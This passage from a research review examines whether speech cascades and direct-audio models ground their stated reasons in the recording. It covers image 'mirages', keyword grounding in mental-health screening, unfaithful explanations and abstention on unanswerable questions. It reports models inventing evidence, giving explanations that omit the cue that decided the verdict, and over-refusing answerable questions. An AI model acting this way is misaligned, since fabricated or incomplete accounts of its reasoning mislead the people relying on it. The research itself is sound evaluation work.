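| Gemini itself | Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini itself | English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| Separate recogniser | Synthetic Russian speech | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Separate recogniser | Russian audiobooks | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Separate recogniser (Whisper) | English medical dictation | 13.8% | 6.9% |

The lower three rows resemble a cascade most closely, because a different model wrote the transcript. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the prompts differed between the two conditions, though those used without audio were stricter. One included instructions for Gemini to add no new facts and to leave anything doubtful unchanged. The counts for audiobooks and dictation come from few correct transcripts and include harmless spelling changes. Voxtral, a second model, rarely edited anything and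 did not show the same pattern.

Some of the changes were harmful. Without the audio, Gemini changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". Where Whisper had written "oxyconosol" for the antifungal drug oxiconazole, Gemini wrote "oxycontin", an opioid. It also left "see you soon" unchanged where the speaker had said "seizure", since the phrase is good English and the prompt discouraged larger edits. With the recording, it got all three right.

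These were mostly replacements. On medical dictation, correction without audio removed about a quarter of the surplus words, many of which were only differences in spacing, such as "post operative". The invented quotation in Fang and colleagues' example therefore seems less typical than a plausible wrong word. Either error can mislead the next model in the pipeline. If that model receives only the corrected text and cites "loss of hearing" as a reason, the transcript supports the reason but the recording does not.

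### Describing images that nobody supplied

A claim about a warm voice goes further than a bad repair, because the language model describes a kind of evidence it never received. The best-known experiment on this behaviour concerns vision. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without any images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". Another copy of GPT-5 classified each response as a "mirage" unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed some uncertainty.

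On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also included an instruction like those common in tests of such models, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," most models produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions. The instruction was meant to keep the models close to the evidence, but it made them invent more, presumably because its wording implies that the evidence is there.

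The invented details could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342". When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the features expected in that tissue. A reader who saw only one of these answers would find nothing wrong with it.

The rates depend on the scoring method and the interface. The judge checked each answer for a hedge or an admission that the image was missing, so a short, confident answer counted as a mirage even if it described no image in detail. Asadi and colleagues sent their questions through developer interfaces. In the companies' own chat products, the models detected the missing image more often, but adding a line that claimed the message had one attachment largely reversed this improvement.

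Asadi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 answer multiple-choice questions from three image benchmarks without the images. It scored higher on all three when the researchers did not mention the missing images than when they told it the images had been removed and asked for its best guess. They suggest that the model works differently when it assumes an image exists, but they did not examine its internal workings.

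### Filling in the missing input from the question

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation based on how developers train these models. A model learns from sets of an image, a question and a correct answer, and training lowers its "loss", a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best model that ignores images has a loss only slightly higher than the best model overall whenever the question already gives away most of the answer:

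extra loss from ignoring the image = I(answer; image | question)

The visual counterpart of the acoustic surplus is the information that an image adds once the question is known. If that amount is small, training does little to make a model use the image.

The second part of the explanation concerns questions without an image. Ordinary training examples always come with a matching image, so training never penalises any particular response to a missing one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then answers as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

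P(answer | question, no image) = sum over possible images of P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

If 90% of the X-rays that accompany questions about fractures show a fracture, the most likely invented X-ray shows one too, and the model describes it. This would also explain why Asadi and colleagues found that invented medical images tended to show disease, because people mostly take and publish medical images when they suspect or find something.

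To test the idea, Ahmed and colleagues trained models on the same questions with blank and wrong images, where the correct response was to decline. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of mirages on such images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. But in four runs on one model, the model also declined to answer 3.5–25.0% of the time when the images were valid. Training on general refusals did not have the same effect. The results fit the explanation, since adding the missing examples made the difference, but teaching a model to decline might reduce inventions whatever their cause. The averaging formula remains an assumption.

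### The closest experiments with sound

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with sound in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*. They replaced the soundtracks of accident videos, such as falls and crashes, with silence and asked six models that accept video and audio about the sound. Five of the six described matching sounds for more than 80% of the silent clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly reported sound in every original clip but recognised the silence in only 13.4% of the muted ones. The models apparently inferred the sound from the picture. A language model that infers a warm voice from friendly words in a transcript would be doing something similar.

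Other experiments leave the audio out or replace it with something uninformative. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, removed the recordings from three benchmarks for direct-audio models. The eight models kept 60% to 72% of their original scores on average. One question, for example, asked for the source of "the moo sound", which can be answered from the wording alone. Random guessing would retain more than a third of the original score on the easiest of these benchmarks, so the figures overstate how much the models could infer. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025) found much the same with silent recordings. The average score on one benchmark was 49.8%, compared with 25.5% for guessing. Both studies measured correct answers, not invented descriptions. In *HalluAudio* (2026), many direct-audio models did invent content, writing fluent and specific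 transcripts of recordings with no intelligible speech. Repeating a question does not always expose an invention. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), a model gave the same verdict in all ten attempts for 92% of questions that the recording did not answer.

A model that receives the audio can give wrong reasons in another way. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni, a direct-audio model, English sitcom lines first as transcripts and then with the audio added. With the audio, it missed less sarcasm but raised more false alarms by calling sincere lines sarcastic, an increase equal to 9.8% of all clips. In its written reasoning for one false alarm, it cited a "high-pitched, drawn-out tone" that supposedly contradicted the words. The recording may well contain such a tone, in which case the model's mistake was in how it interpreted the tone. When the researchers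 altered only the pitch and pauses of sincere lines, false alarms reached up to 60%. Some direct-audio models seem to make little use of the voice. Billa found that one of them, Ultravox, gave nearly the same answers as a matching cascade on tasks that can be solved from the words alone. When Billa removed information about pitch and loudness from Ultravox's internal values, its accuracy on sarcasm fell by only 4 percentage points.

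### How much applies to a cascade

The vision results don't give a rate for cascades. Asadi and colleagues' models had no image, while the language model in a cascade has a transcript, which often contains clues about mood. Its guesses about a voice might therefore be right more often than guesses about a missing X-ray. Ahmed and colleagues' explanation of why models learn to ignore images doesn't apply to cascades either, because a text-only language model has no audio input to ignore.

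The idea of filling in a missing input from context applies more easily to speech. Novels and scripts often describe a voice alongside the words spoken, so a language model trained on them has probably learned which tones go with which words. An angry complaint suggests a raised voice, much as a question about a fracture suggests a broken bone. Similarly, a model drafting a medical note after a telephone call may report a physical examination because medical notes usually include one. These are inferences from the vision results, and testing them would require transcripts whose wording stays the same while the speaker's tone changes.

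The effect of the prompt probably carries over too. "Listen to this call and describe the customer's tone" implies that the language model has the audio, just as the instruction about visual evidence implied an image. In a cascade this is false for every call, not only when an upload fails. Developers could state in the prompt that the model has only a transcript and cannot hear the speaker. Asadi and colleagues' results suggest that this would change the model's behaviour, but they compared accuracy in that experiment and did not count invented descriptions.

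## Do the words and cues cited as reasons appear in the recording?

In the most detailed study of a cascade so far, two of three language models mostly cited words that were in the transcript. But the researchers counted matches only in transcripts made by people, so the result doesn't cover errors made by the speech recogniser, including words it invents. Nobody appears to have checked a cascade's stated reasons against the recording. The closest evidence comes from studies that compared direct-audio models' explanations with the audio.

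### Keywords as evidence for anxiety and depression

Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, asked language models to estimate people's levels of anxiety and depression from a minute or two of their speech. The 111 speakers recorded themselves at home in Scotland during a Covid-19 lockdown, describing their daily lives in about 150 words on average. On the same day, each speaker filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, a questionnaire that gives separate scores from 0 to 21 for anxiety and depression.

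Each recording had four transcripts, one made by a person and the others by Whisper large-v3, medium and small, which had word error rates of 8.6%, 9.3% and 10.1%. Three language models, Phi-4, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, processed every transcript three times. They were prompted to look for signs such as worry, hopelessness and hesitation, estimate both scores, and provide "keywords from the transcript that influenced each prediction."

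The estimates ranked the speakers only moderately well, correlating with the questionnaire scores at 0.34 to 0.56. Replacing the human transcript with a Whisper transcript moved the estimates of Phi-4 and Gemma by a point or less on average. Llama's estimates moved by up to 2.1 points and became less consistent across repeated runs. Agreement among its three anxiety estimates fell from 0.75 with human transcripts to 0.36 with transcripts from Whisper small, where 1 is perfect agreement.

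Loweimi and colleagues then searched the human transcripts for the keywords the models had cited. They found 93.0% to 94.6% of the keywords from Phi-4 and Gemma, but only 77.4% of Llama's keywords for anxiety and 80.8% for depression.

The models agreed much more about the scores than about the evidence. The correlation between two models' scores reached 0.87. To compare keywords, the researchers used Jaccard similarity:

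overlap = keywords that both models cited ÷ all different keywords that either model cited

If two models cite five keywords each and have one in common, they share one of nine distinct keywords, an overlap of 0.11. The overlap between models was 0.22 to 0.25 for anxiety and 0.07 to 0.17 for depression. Models also often cited different keywords when they processed the same transcript again. The overlap between runs of the same model was 0.41 to 0.67 for anxiety and 0.21 to 0.62 for depression.

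Loweimi and colleagues conclude that presenting one model's keywords as the reason for a score overstates how certain the reasoning is. That seems right, but correlation and overlap are different measures, so the size of the gap between them means little. An anxious speaker may also say several anxious things, and two models can reasonably pick different ones. The researchers don't mention allowing for near matches in this comparison, so "worried" and "very worried" may have counted as different evidence.

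### What a match in the transcript proves

A careful human transcript contains nearly the same words as the recording, so checking these keywords against the transcript is almost the same as checking them against the recording. The 93% is a fair estimate of how often two language models cite real words when given a good transcript. It covers only the step from text to stated reason, and it covers only words because the prompt asked for keywords and gave the models little room to describe a flat or trembling voice.

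The matching was lenient. A keyword counted as found if the same string of letters occurred anywhere in the transcript, so "ill" would match the end of "still". Near matches counted too, if they scored above 80 out of 100 in a program that compares strings of text:

score = 100 × 2 × characters shared in the same order ÷ total characters in both strings

Suppose a speaker says "I can cope with it" and a model cites the keyword "I can't cope". The keyword has 12 characters, including spaces, and shares 10 of them with the 12-character stretch "I can cope w". The score is 100 × 20 ÷ 24, or 83, so the keyword passes although it reverses the meaning. An exact match can also reverse the meaning, as when a model cites "worried" from "I'm not worried".

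Other keywords failed the check without being false. Llama often wrote clinical labels such as "lack of motivation" and "social withdrawal" instead of quotations. The check counts such a label as ungrounded even if it fairly summarizes a speaker's description of staying in bed all day. But Llama may have copied "lack of motivation" from the researchers' prompt, which gave it as an example of a sign of depression. A lower score therefore reflects both loose summaries and invented evidence.

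A keyword that appears in the recording can still be poor evidence. The most common keyword for anxiety was "erm", which the prompt had listed as a sign of hesitation. Phi-4's anxiety estimates matched the questionnaire slightly better with transcripts from Whisper small (a correlation of 0.50) than with human ones (0.47). Loweimi and colleagues think that Phi-4 had wrongly treated "erm" as a sign of anxiety in older speakers, and that Whisper improved the estimates by often deleting it. But the correlation fell to 0.43 with Whisper large-v3, which deletes words at a similar rate, so this explanation is doubtful.

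If the researchers had searched Whisper's transcripts instead, the check would have accepted any words that Whisper invented and a model cited, and it could have rejected words that were actually spoken. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, researchers listened to recordings for 12 test questions because a program had failed to find the correct answer in an automatic transcript. In eight cases the answer was clearly audible, but the recogniser had garbled a name, turning "Monterey" into "Ontario" and "Jean Ribault" into "Rebolt". In three cases the answer was not audible in the part of the recording they used. They dropped the last question because of a dubious near match between "Social Charter" and "Social Chapter". The program was checking test answers rather than reasons given by a model, and the researchers listened only to the recordings for questions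 it flagged.

Recordings from clinics can be much harder to transcribe than the lockdown recordings. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) reports a WER of 45.2% for a Whisper-based system on 92 visits to primary-care doctors. That figure is probably too high, partly because the human transcripts contained notes about non-speech sounds and placeholders for names. A small rise in WER can also matter. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added steady background noise to clinical conversations. WER rose by only 0.71 percentage points, but the rate of unsafe outputs nearly doubled. Some small changes in the sound reversed the clinical meaning, and a safeguard that looks for each quotation in the transcript would accept a reversed statement.

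### A hypothetical set of 1,000 cited phrases

The difference between the two kinds of grounding depends on how many phrases a recogniser invents and how often the language model cites them. All figures in the following example are hypothetical.

Suppose Whisper invented 1% of the phrases in its transcripts and made no other mistakes. A cascade cites 1,000 phrases as reasons, and a program finds 940 of them in the transcripts. The language model made up the other 60, which are not in the recordings either.

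If the language model picks phrases without regard to their content, about 9 of the 940 phrases found in the transcript (1%) are invented and do not appear in the recording. The transcript check is then nearly accurate, since 94.0% of the cited phrases are in the transcript and 93.1% are in the recording.

But a model that has to justify a verdict looks for phrases that support it. If the transcripts contain 10,000 phrases, 100 are invented and 9,900 are real. Suppose the invented ones are so striking that each is ten times as likely as a real one to end up as a reason. The 100 invented phrases then carry as much weight as 1,000 ordinary ones, and their share of the citations is 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 9,900), or 9.2%. More generally:

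invented share of citations found in the transcript = k × p ÷ (k × p + 1 − p)

Here p is the fraction of phrases in the transcripts that are invented, and k is how many times as likely the model is to cite an invented phrase as a real one.

| k (hypothetical) | Found in the transcript | Of these, invented by Whisper | Found in the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 940 (94.0%) | 2 | 938 (93.8%) |
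| 1 | 940 (94.0%) | 9 | 931 (93.1%) |
| 5 | 940 (94.0%) | 45 | 895 (89.5%) |
| 10 | 940 (94.0%) | 86 | 854 (85.4%) |
| 20 | 940 (94.0%) | 158 | 782 (78.2%) |

In every row, 94.0% of the cited phrases pass the transcript check. At k = 20, more than a fifth of the cited phrases are absent from the recording, and most of those would pass the check.

Nobody seems to have measured k, and it probably depends on the task. A model would likely cite "Thank you so much" to show that a customer is satisfied, but the phrase would be little evidence of depression, so k could be well above 1 in the heating call and below 1 in mental health screening. Koenecke and colleagues found invented violence and illness in Whisper transcripts, and either would stand out more in a screening interview.

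The value of p matters just as much. If only 0.1% of Whisper's phrases were invented, a k of 10 would put about 9 invented phrases among the 940, no more than in the second row. Koenecke and colleagues' rate of 1.4% can't be used for p, because it is a share of segments, not phrases.

An average can also hide a few very bad cases. Suppose the 1,000 phrases come from 100 recordings, ten from each, and the 86 invented phrases in the fourth row all come from 12 recordings. About seven in ten of the reasons given for those 12 people would then be based on words that nobody said.

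### Explanations from models that receive the audio

Researchers can test the explanations of direct-audio models by changing the sound. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this with two openly available models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. They asked each model to reason step by step about a recording, then asked again after adding heavy noise or replacing some or all of the recording with silence. Another language model rated the similarity of the two explanations from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning).

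On a general set of audio questions, Audio Flamingo's explanations scored 4.41 with a fifth of the recording silenced and 3.65 with all of it silenced. With noise at 100 times the power of the original sound, they scored 3.57. The model often kept describing sounds that were no longer there. Qwen more often wrote that it could hear nothing, and its score on questions about animal sounds fell from 4.68 with a fifth of the recording silenced to 2.35 with all of it silenced. But these scores don't count invented sounds. Two explanations of the same question will share some content whatever the recording contains, and an explanation that invents a different animal would get a low score.

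Mousavi and colleagues also edited the explanations and had the models answer from the edited versions. Paraphrasing an explanation hardly affected the answer, but cutting it short, adding mistakes or replacing it with filler text often changed it. The answers depended on the content of the stated reasoning, unlike the post-rationalised citations that Wallat and colleagues describe. If the same is true of a cascade, an invented cue may help produce a wrong verdict. The experiment shows that a supplied explanation can influence a model's answer, which is slightly weaker than showing that the model's original answer depended on its own explanation.

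In *AudioProcessBench*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) counted mistakes in 3,872 explanations that six direct-audio models had written for difficult questions about speech, music and other sounds. They split the explanations into 23,497 steps. Two other models with access to the audio labelled each step, and people reviewed the steps where the labels differed and a sample of the rest.

About 41% of the steps were wrong. In 13.3% of all steps, the model missed a sound, speaker or vocal cue that was present or invented one that wasn't. Another 11.1% misdescribed a quality such as tone, emotion or volume, and 4.9% got words or their meaning wrong. The 41% counts some mistakes more than once, because steps that relied on an earlier error were also marked wrong. The figure also doesn't represent everyday use, because the models answered fewer than half of these questions correctly.

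In a qualitative analysis of failed explanations from four models, *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a benchmark of spoken passages in more than 100 languages and dialects, attributed over 85% of errors to faulty logic. The models had quoted the speech accurately but combined the facts wrongly or ignored a "not" in the question. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, classified only 8.6% of wrong steps as errors of pure reasoning. The kind of question probably accounts for much of the difference, because a passage of speech can often be reduced to words, which these models handle better than other sounds.

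*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) used recordings of people who had held a hand in cold or warm water while reading neutral sentences and stating how much pain they felt. Seven direct-audio models detected pain fairly well to almost perfectly when the speaker stated a rating, but did no better than chance when only the voice could reveal it. One of them, gpt-realtime, reported pain for 6.3% of the neutral sentences from the text alone. Given the audio, it reported pain for 85.0% of the clips labelled "no pain", though that label covered ratings from 1 to 3 out of 10, so some of those speakers did feel mild discomfort. The study did not ask the models for reasons, but any reason for these answers would have had to come from the voice.

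Models can report some properties of sound accurately after suitable training. *VeriSpoof* (2026) describes a model that looks for faked speech and reports measurable properties of the recording before giving its verdict. The model reported the loudness of the speech correctly for at least 95% of recordings and the ratio of speech to background noise for 88% to 99%. It was less reliable about distortion from overloaded recording equipment, which it reported correctly for 73% of recordings in one test set. Software can check these reports by calculating the same properties, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a voice is warm.

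### Explanations that leave out the deciding cue

An explanation can also be true but omit what changed the verdict. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied six models that judge the quality of speech recordings. Five of the models explain their judgments. The researchers changed one property of a recording at a time, asked the models to compare the changed version with the original, and searched the explanations for words that named the change.

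When the researchers made a clip 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else, all five models that compare pairs of clips preferred the louder one, on average 57.8% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers then searched the explanations that one model, UniSRM, gave in the loudness test. None contained "loud", "loudness" or "volume", only 0.94% mentioned amplitude, decibels or level, and all used general words such as "prosody", "naturalness" or "quality".

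This result is weaker than it looks because UniSRM chose the louder clip just 57.5% of the time. Loudness probably didn't decide most of its verdicts, so an honest explanation of them would not need to mention it. The test with silence is more convincing. When the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, UniSRM preferred that clip only 6.9% of the time. The silence must have decided most of these verdicts, yet the word "silence" never appeared in the explanations, and only 1.25% used words such as "padding" or "leading".

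The models named repetition more often. When a clip contained the same speech twice, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the repetition in 5.7% of its explanations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 27.9%. In another test, SpeechJudge-GRM compared two recordings of one speaker saying the same sentence, once neutrally and once sadly. It scored the neutral version 9 and the sad version 2, describing the sad one as "very flat and robotic" and criticizing its slow pace and pauses. Those features may well be audible, but the model treated them as defects rather than as possible signs of sadness.

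Huo and colleagues point out that their search depended on particular words. An explanation that mentions "prosody" might refer to the right cue without naming it. A cascade's language model can't respond to loudness directly, but something else in the prompt or transcript could likewise influence its verdict without being mentioned in the explanation. Checking each cited item against the recording would not find such an omission.

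### The missing test of a whole cascade

Some researchers ask cascades about vocal cues, but they test the final scores and not the descriptions. In *Reading between the Lines*, Braun, Rüggeberg and colleagues (2026) used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe clinical interviews with 154 German-speaking patients. They then asked language models to rate from the transcript, among other things, how tired the patient appeared, how fast the patient spoke and how pronounced the emotional tone was. The transcripts included the length of each pause in seconds, which gives the models some basis for judging fluency but almost none for judging tone.

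The best results from the automatic transcripts were close to the experts' ratings, with an average error of 0.60 points for depression and 0.76 for dementia on a scale from 0 to 4. A rating of tiredness could improve the predicted score even if the patient did not sound tired, for example because the model inferred tiredness from a complaint about poor sleep. The psychologists' interview form had a checkbox for signs of fatigue, so it may be possible to compare the model's tiredness ratings with what the psychologists observed, but Braun and colleagues report only the errors in the final scores.

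For *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a project on reasoning about audio, twelve graduate students listened to each clip before judging its explanations. They marked any sound or quality that had "no audible basis in the audio", such as a barking dog in a clip without one. The same instructions would work for directly testing the reasons that a cascade gives.

Much of the material needed to check the cited words is already available. Loweimi and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model, transcript and run. Of these, 27 used Whisper's transcripts, and human transcripts exist for the same recordings. Searching both versions for the keywords cited in those 27 combinations would show how many appear only in Whisper's transcripts.

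## Does the system notice when the recording holds no answer?

The system often does not notice. If a manager asks which technician repaired the heating and the customer never named one, a cascade should decline to answer. In what seems to be the first experiment to measure this for a cascade, the system answered about two thirds of such questions on recordings of people reading aloud, despite instructions in its prompt to decline. A direct-audio model did no better. The researchers did not ask either system for its reasons, so the experiment tests only whether the recording supports the answer.

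### Two systems, two prompts

Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, gave each system a recording and a written question. In the cascade, Whisper medium transcribed the recording and Qwen2.5-7B answered from the transcript. The direct-audio model was Qwen2-Audio, which is similar in size. Some questions had no answer in the recording, for example because the speaker never mentioned the person in the question, or mentioned the person but not the detail asked about.

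The plain prompt told the system to listen to the audio and answer. The second prompt told it to use only information from the audio and, if the audio lacked the answer, to reply "The audio does not provide that information." The cascade's language model received the same instruction to listen, after a line explaining that it had a transcript. The researchers counted every substantive answer to an unanswerable question as a hallucination, and every abstention on an answerable question as an over-refusal.

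The researchers began with 100 questions about passages read by a synthetic voice. A language model wrote most of these questions, including the 40 unanswerable ones. The researchers then used 376 questions about passages that 40 people had read aloud. Of these questions, 235 were unanswerable, and people had written those to look answerable. The researchers cut the human recordings to 30 seconds, the most that Qwen2-Audio can process.

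| Voice | System | Prompt | Unanswerable questions answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Cascade | Plain | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Synthetic | Cascade | May abstain | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Synthetic | Qwen2-Audio | Plain | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| Synthetic | Qwen2-Audio | May abstain | 17.5% | 61.7% |
| Human | Cascade | Plain | 87.2% | 0.7% |
| Human | Cascade | May abstain | 67.7% | 11.3% |
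| Human | Qwen2-Audio | Plain | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Human | Qwen2-Audio | May abstain | 69.8% | 0.7% |

On synthetic speech, the cascade answered only one of the 40 unanswerable questions when it was allowed to abstain. Under the plain prompt, Qwen2-Audio answered nearly all of them, for example naming Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Luther's writings of 1521. When allowed to abstain, it answered far fewer, but it also refused most of the questions that the recordings did answer. The researchers first concluded that Qwen2-Audio's speech recognition was good enough but its reasoning was poor, since a language model could detect the missing information from a transcript of the same audio.

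That conclusion did not hold for the human recordings. The cascade answered 159 of the 235 unanswerable questions and Qwen2-Audio answered 164, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cascade also refused 16 of the 141 answerable questions, while Qwen2-Audio refused one.

In Nesterenko and colleagues' tests on human speech, both systems declined far too few questions, but they didn't decline at random. When Qwen2-Audio declined a question, it was right 71 times out of 72, and the cascade was right 76 times out of 92. Both figures are raised by the fact that well over half of the questions were unanswerable. Nesterenko and colleagues nevertheless argue that the instruction makes a system abstain indiscriminately, and they turn to a probe of the model's internal values instead.

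### The same questions in two voices

The two sets differed in their questions as well as their voices. To isolate the effect of the voice, the researchers asked the same 214 questions about synthetic and human recordings of 26 passages. When allowed to abstain, the cascade answered 11.1% of the 126 unanswerable questions with the synthetic voice and 65.9% with the human voice. Qwen2-Audio answered 78.6% and 72.2% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

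The published figures are enough to reconstruct what happened to each of the 126 questions in the cascade:

| | Answered with human voice | Not answered with human voice |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered with synthetic voice** | 11 | 3 |
| **Not answered with synthetic voice** | 72 | 40 |

The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the 75 questions where the outcome changed. If the recording made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split as uneven as 72 to 3 would be less than one in a trillion. Several questions share a passage, so one bad transcript could affect a group of them. This makes the real uncertainty larger, but hardly large enough to explain the result.

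Qwen2-Audio abstained about as often after the same change of recording, so the researchers attribute the cascade's collapse to Whisper. Errors in names, such as "Ontario" for "Monterey" or "Can Balik" for "Khanbaliq", help explain why the cascade's accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 86.4% to 71.6%. The human recordings may differ from the synthetic ones in background noise, microphones and reading mistakes as well as voice, so the test measures the effect of changing the whole recording, not just the voice.

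It is less obvious why a bad transcript would make a language model answer when it should decline, but near-matches may be one reason. Suppose a speaker says a company opened in Monterey, and the question asks when it opened in Montreal. With a clean transcript, the model can recognize that the cities differ. If the transcript is full of misspelled names, the model may treat "Monterey" as a misspelling of "Montreal" and give the date. The researchers didn't test this, and they don't report Whisper's word error rate or how many words it invented.

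Qwen2-Audio was sensitive to the questions instead. On synthetic speech, it answered 17.5% of the unanswerable questions written by a language model but 78.6% of those written by people to look answerable. The passages and recording lengths also differed between the two tests, so this comparison is weaker than the paired one.

### What a perfect transcript would show

Nesterenko and colleagues ran two systems with two prompts, but did not give Qwen2.5-7B a correct transcript of the human recordings in any of those runs. A correct transcript is available because the speakers were reading known passages. In the paired set, both voices speak the same text, so one extra run with that text would provide a baseline for both.

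If Qwen2.5-7B answered about 11% of the unanswerable questions from the correct text, Whisper's mistakes would account for nearly all of the rise to 65.9%. If it answered about 66%, the low rate on synthetic speech would need explaining, and better transcription would probably not help.

The paper nevertheless rules out "a better front-end in front of a text model" as a solution. Its paired test suggests that a better front-end could help, because the same language model did far better when the speech was easy to transcribe. Whisper medium is not the most accurate version of Whisper, and a stronger recogniser might considerably improve the cascade's abstention.

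A study of spoken questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, includes this kind of control. Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026), in *VākQA*, took 2,001 questions from quiz videos and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash in several forms. They scored the answers from 1 to 5:

| What Gemini received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The correct text of the question | 3.63 |
| A transcript from the better recogniser | 3.40 |
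| The audio of the question | 3.28 |
| A transcript from the weaker recogniser | 3.09 |

Direct audio therefore beat one cascade and lost to another with the same language model. Both routes produced confident mistakes. One recogniser garbled the word for ringworm, and Gemini named heat rather than fungus as the cause. When Gemini received the audio directly, it apparently confused the similar words for "fruit" and "festival", and named a festival as the state fruit of Telangana. The better recogniser may have had an unfair advantage, because Akkiraju and colleagues had used it to find the questions in the videos. The test also measured general knowledge, so it doesn't show whether Gemini would notice that a recording lacks an answer.

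### Direct-audio models can behave like cascades

Removing the separate transcript might avoid the trouble that transcription causes. To test how much difference this makes, Billa paired each of three direct-audio models with a cascade built on the same language model, so any difference between the two should come from how they handle the sound. Ultravox, for example, contains Llama-3.1-8B, so it was paired with Whisper large-v3 followed by Llama-3.1-8B.

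Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On news topics, κ for Ultravox and its cascade was 0.93. With four equally common topics, chance agreement would be about 25%, so a κ of 0.93 means that the two systems chose the same topic for about 95% of items. They also tended to make the same mistakes:

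| Task | κ | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.93 | 96% | 33% |
| Everyday reasoning | 0.78 | 85% | 25% |
| Positive or negative sentence | 0.75 | Only one wrong answer possible | – |
| Sarcasm | 0.55 | Only one wrong answer possible | – |
| Emotion | 0.52 | 68% | 17% |

The lower agreement on sarcasm and emotion could mean that Ultravox was using the voice, but on both tasks it was less accurate than Whisper with Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger cascade than its partner. Qwen2-Audio differed more from its own partner, with a κ of only 0.05 on sarcasm, but its accuracy on that task was 52.8%, barely better than guessing, so the difference was not useful.

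Billa also looked for a hidden transcript inside Ultravox by converting the values in its last layer into words. About a third of the resulting tokens appeared in the correct transcript. Where a speaker had said "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the recovered text included "the House of Commons in July". A separate copy of Llama, given this rough text, chose nearly the same news topics as Ultravox (κ of 0.94). On the three other tasks tested, agreement was much lower (κ between 0.14 and 0.25), so the words Billa recovered cannot be all that Ultravox uses.

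In a further test, Billa erased the information about words from the model's internal values, and Ultravox's accuracy fell to 0.3% or less on every task. Erasing an equally large random part lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.8 percentage points on the three tasks that depend on words. Billa concludes that the model depends on its internal text. That is plausible, but the near-zero scores suggest that the erasure also destroyed the model's ability to give a valid answer, because a model that had only lost the transcript could still guess, and guessing would score about 25% on news topics.

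A model's reasons are harder to check when the transcript is hidden. If a direct-audio model invents words internally, a supervisor sees only the final claim and has no transcript to compare with the recording.

### Conflicting results in noise

Billa added background babble, the sound of several people talking at once. At 0 decibels, where the babble is as strong as the speech, the cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points on the tasks that depend on words. The direct-audio models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of those tasks. In quiet conditions, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2 points ahead of the cascade at judging whether sentences were positive or negative, but it was 5.6 points behind at 0 decibels. The recordings all used synthetic voices, which Nesterenko and colleagues later found to make cascades look better than they are.

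Jung and Choi found the reverse with their spoken Korean questions about written passages. They compared the cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes audio directly and is built on a similar language model.

| Condition | Cascade, exact answers | Direct audio, exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct written question | 72.9% | Not reported |
| Clean speech | 72.3% | 76.1% |
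| Noise as strong as the speech | 67.8% | 72.5% |
| Noise ten times as strong | 45.6% | 55.5% |

Qwen2.5-Omni scored higher than the cascade at every noise level, but better speech recognition can't explain all of its lead. On clean speech, it scored 3.2 points more than the cascade's language model did with the correct written question, so it must have been better at finding answers in the passage or at giving them in the expected form. It is fairer to compare how much each system's score fell with noise. When the noise was as strong as the speech, the cascade lost 4.5 points and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 3.6. With noise ten times as strong as the speech, the losses were 26.7 and 20.6 points, so direct audio had a clear advantage only in very heavy noise.

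Using a larger language model did little to make up for a bad transcript. Jung and Choi tested four language models on Whisper transcripts, and in the worst noise each scored between 63% and 69% of what it had scored when given the correct written question. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 67% of its score, compared with 63% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

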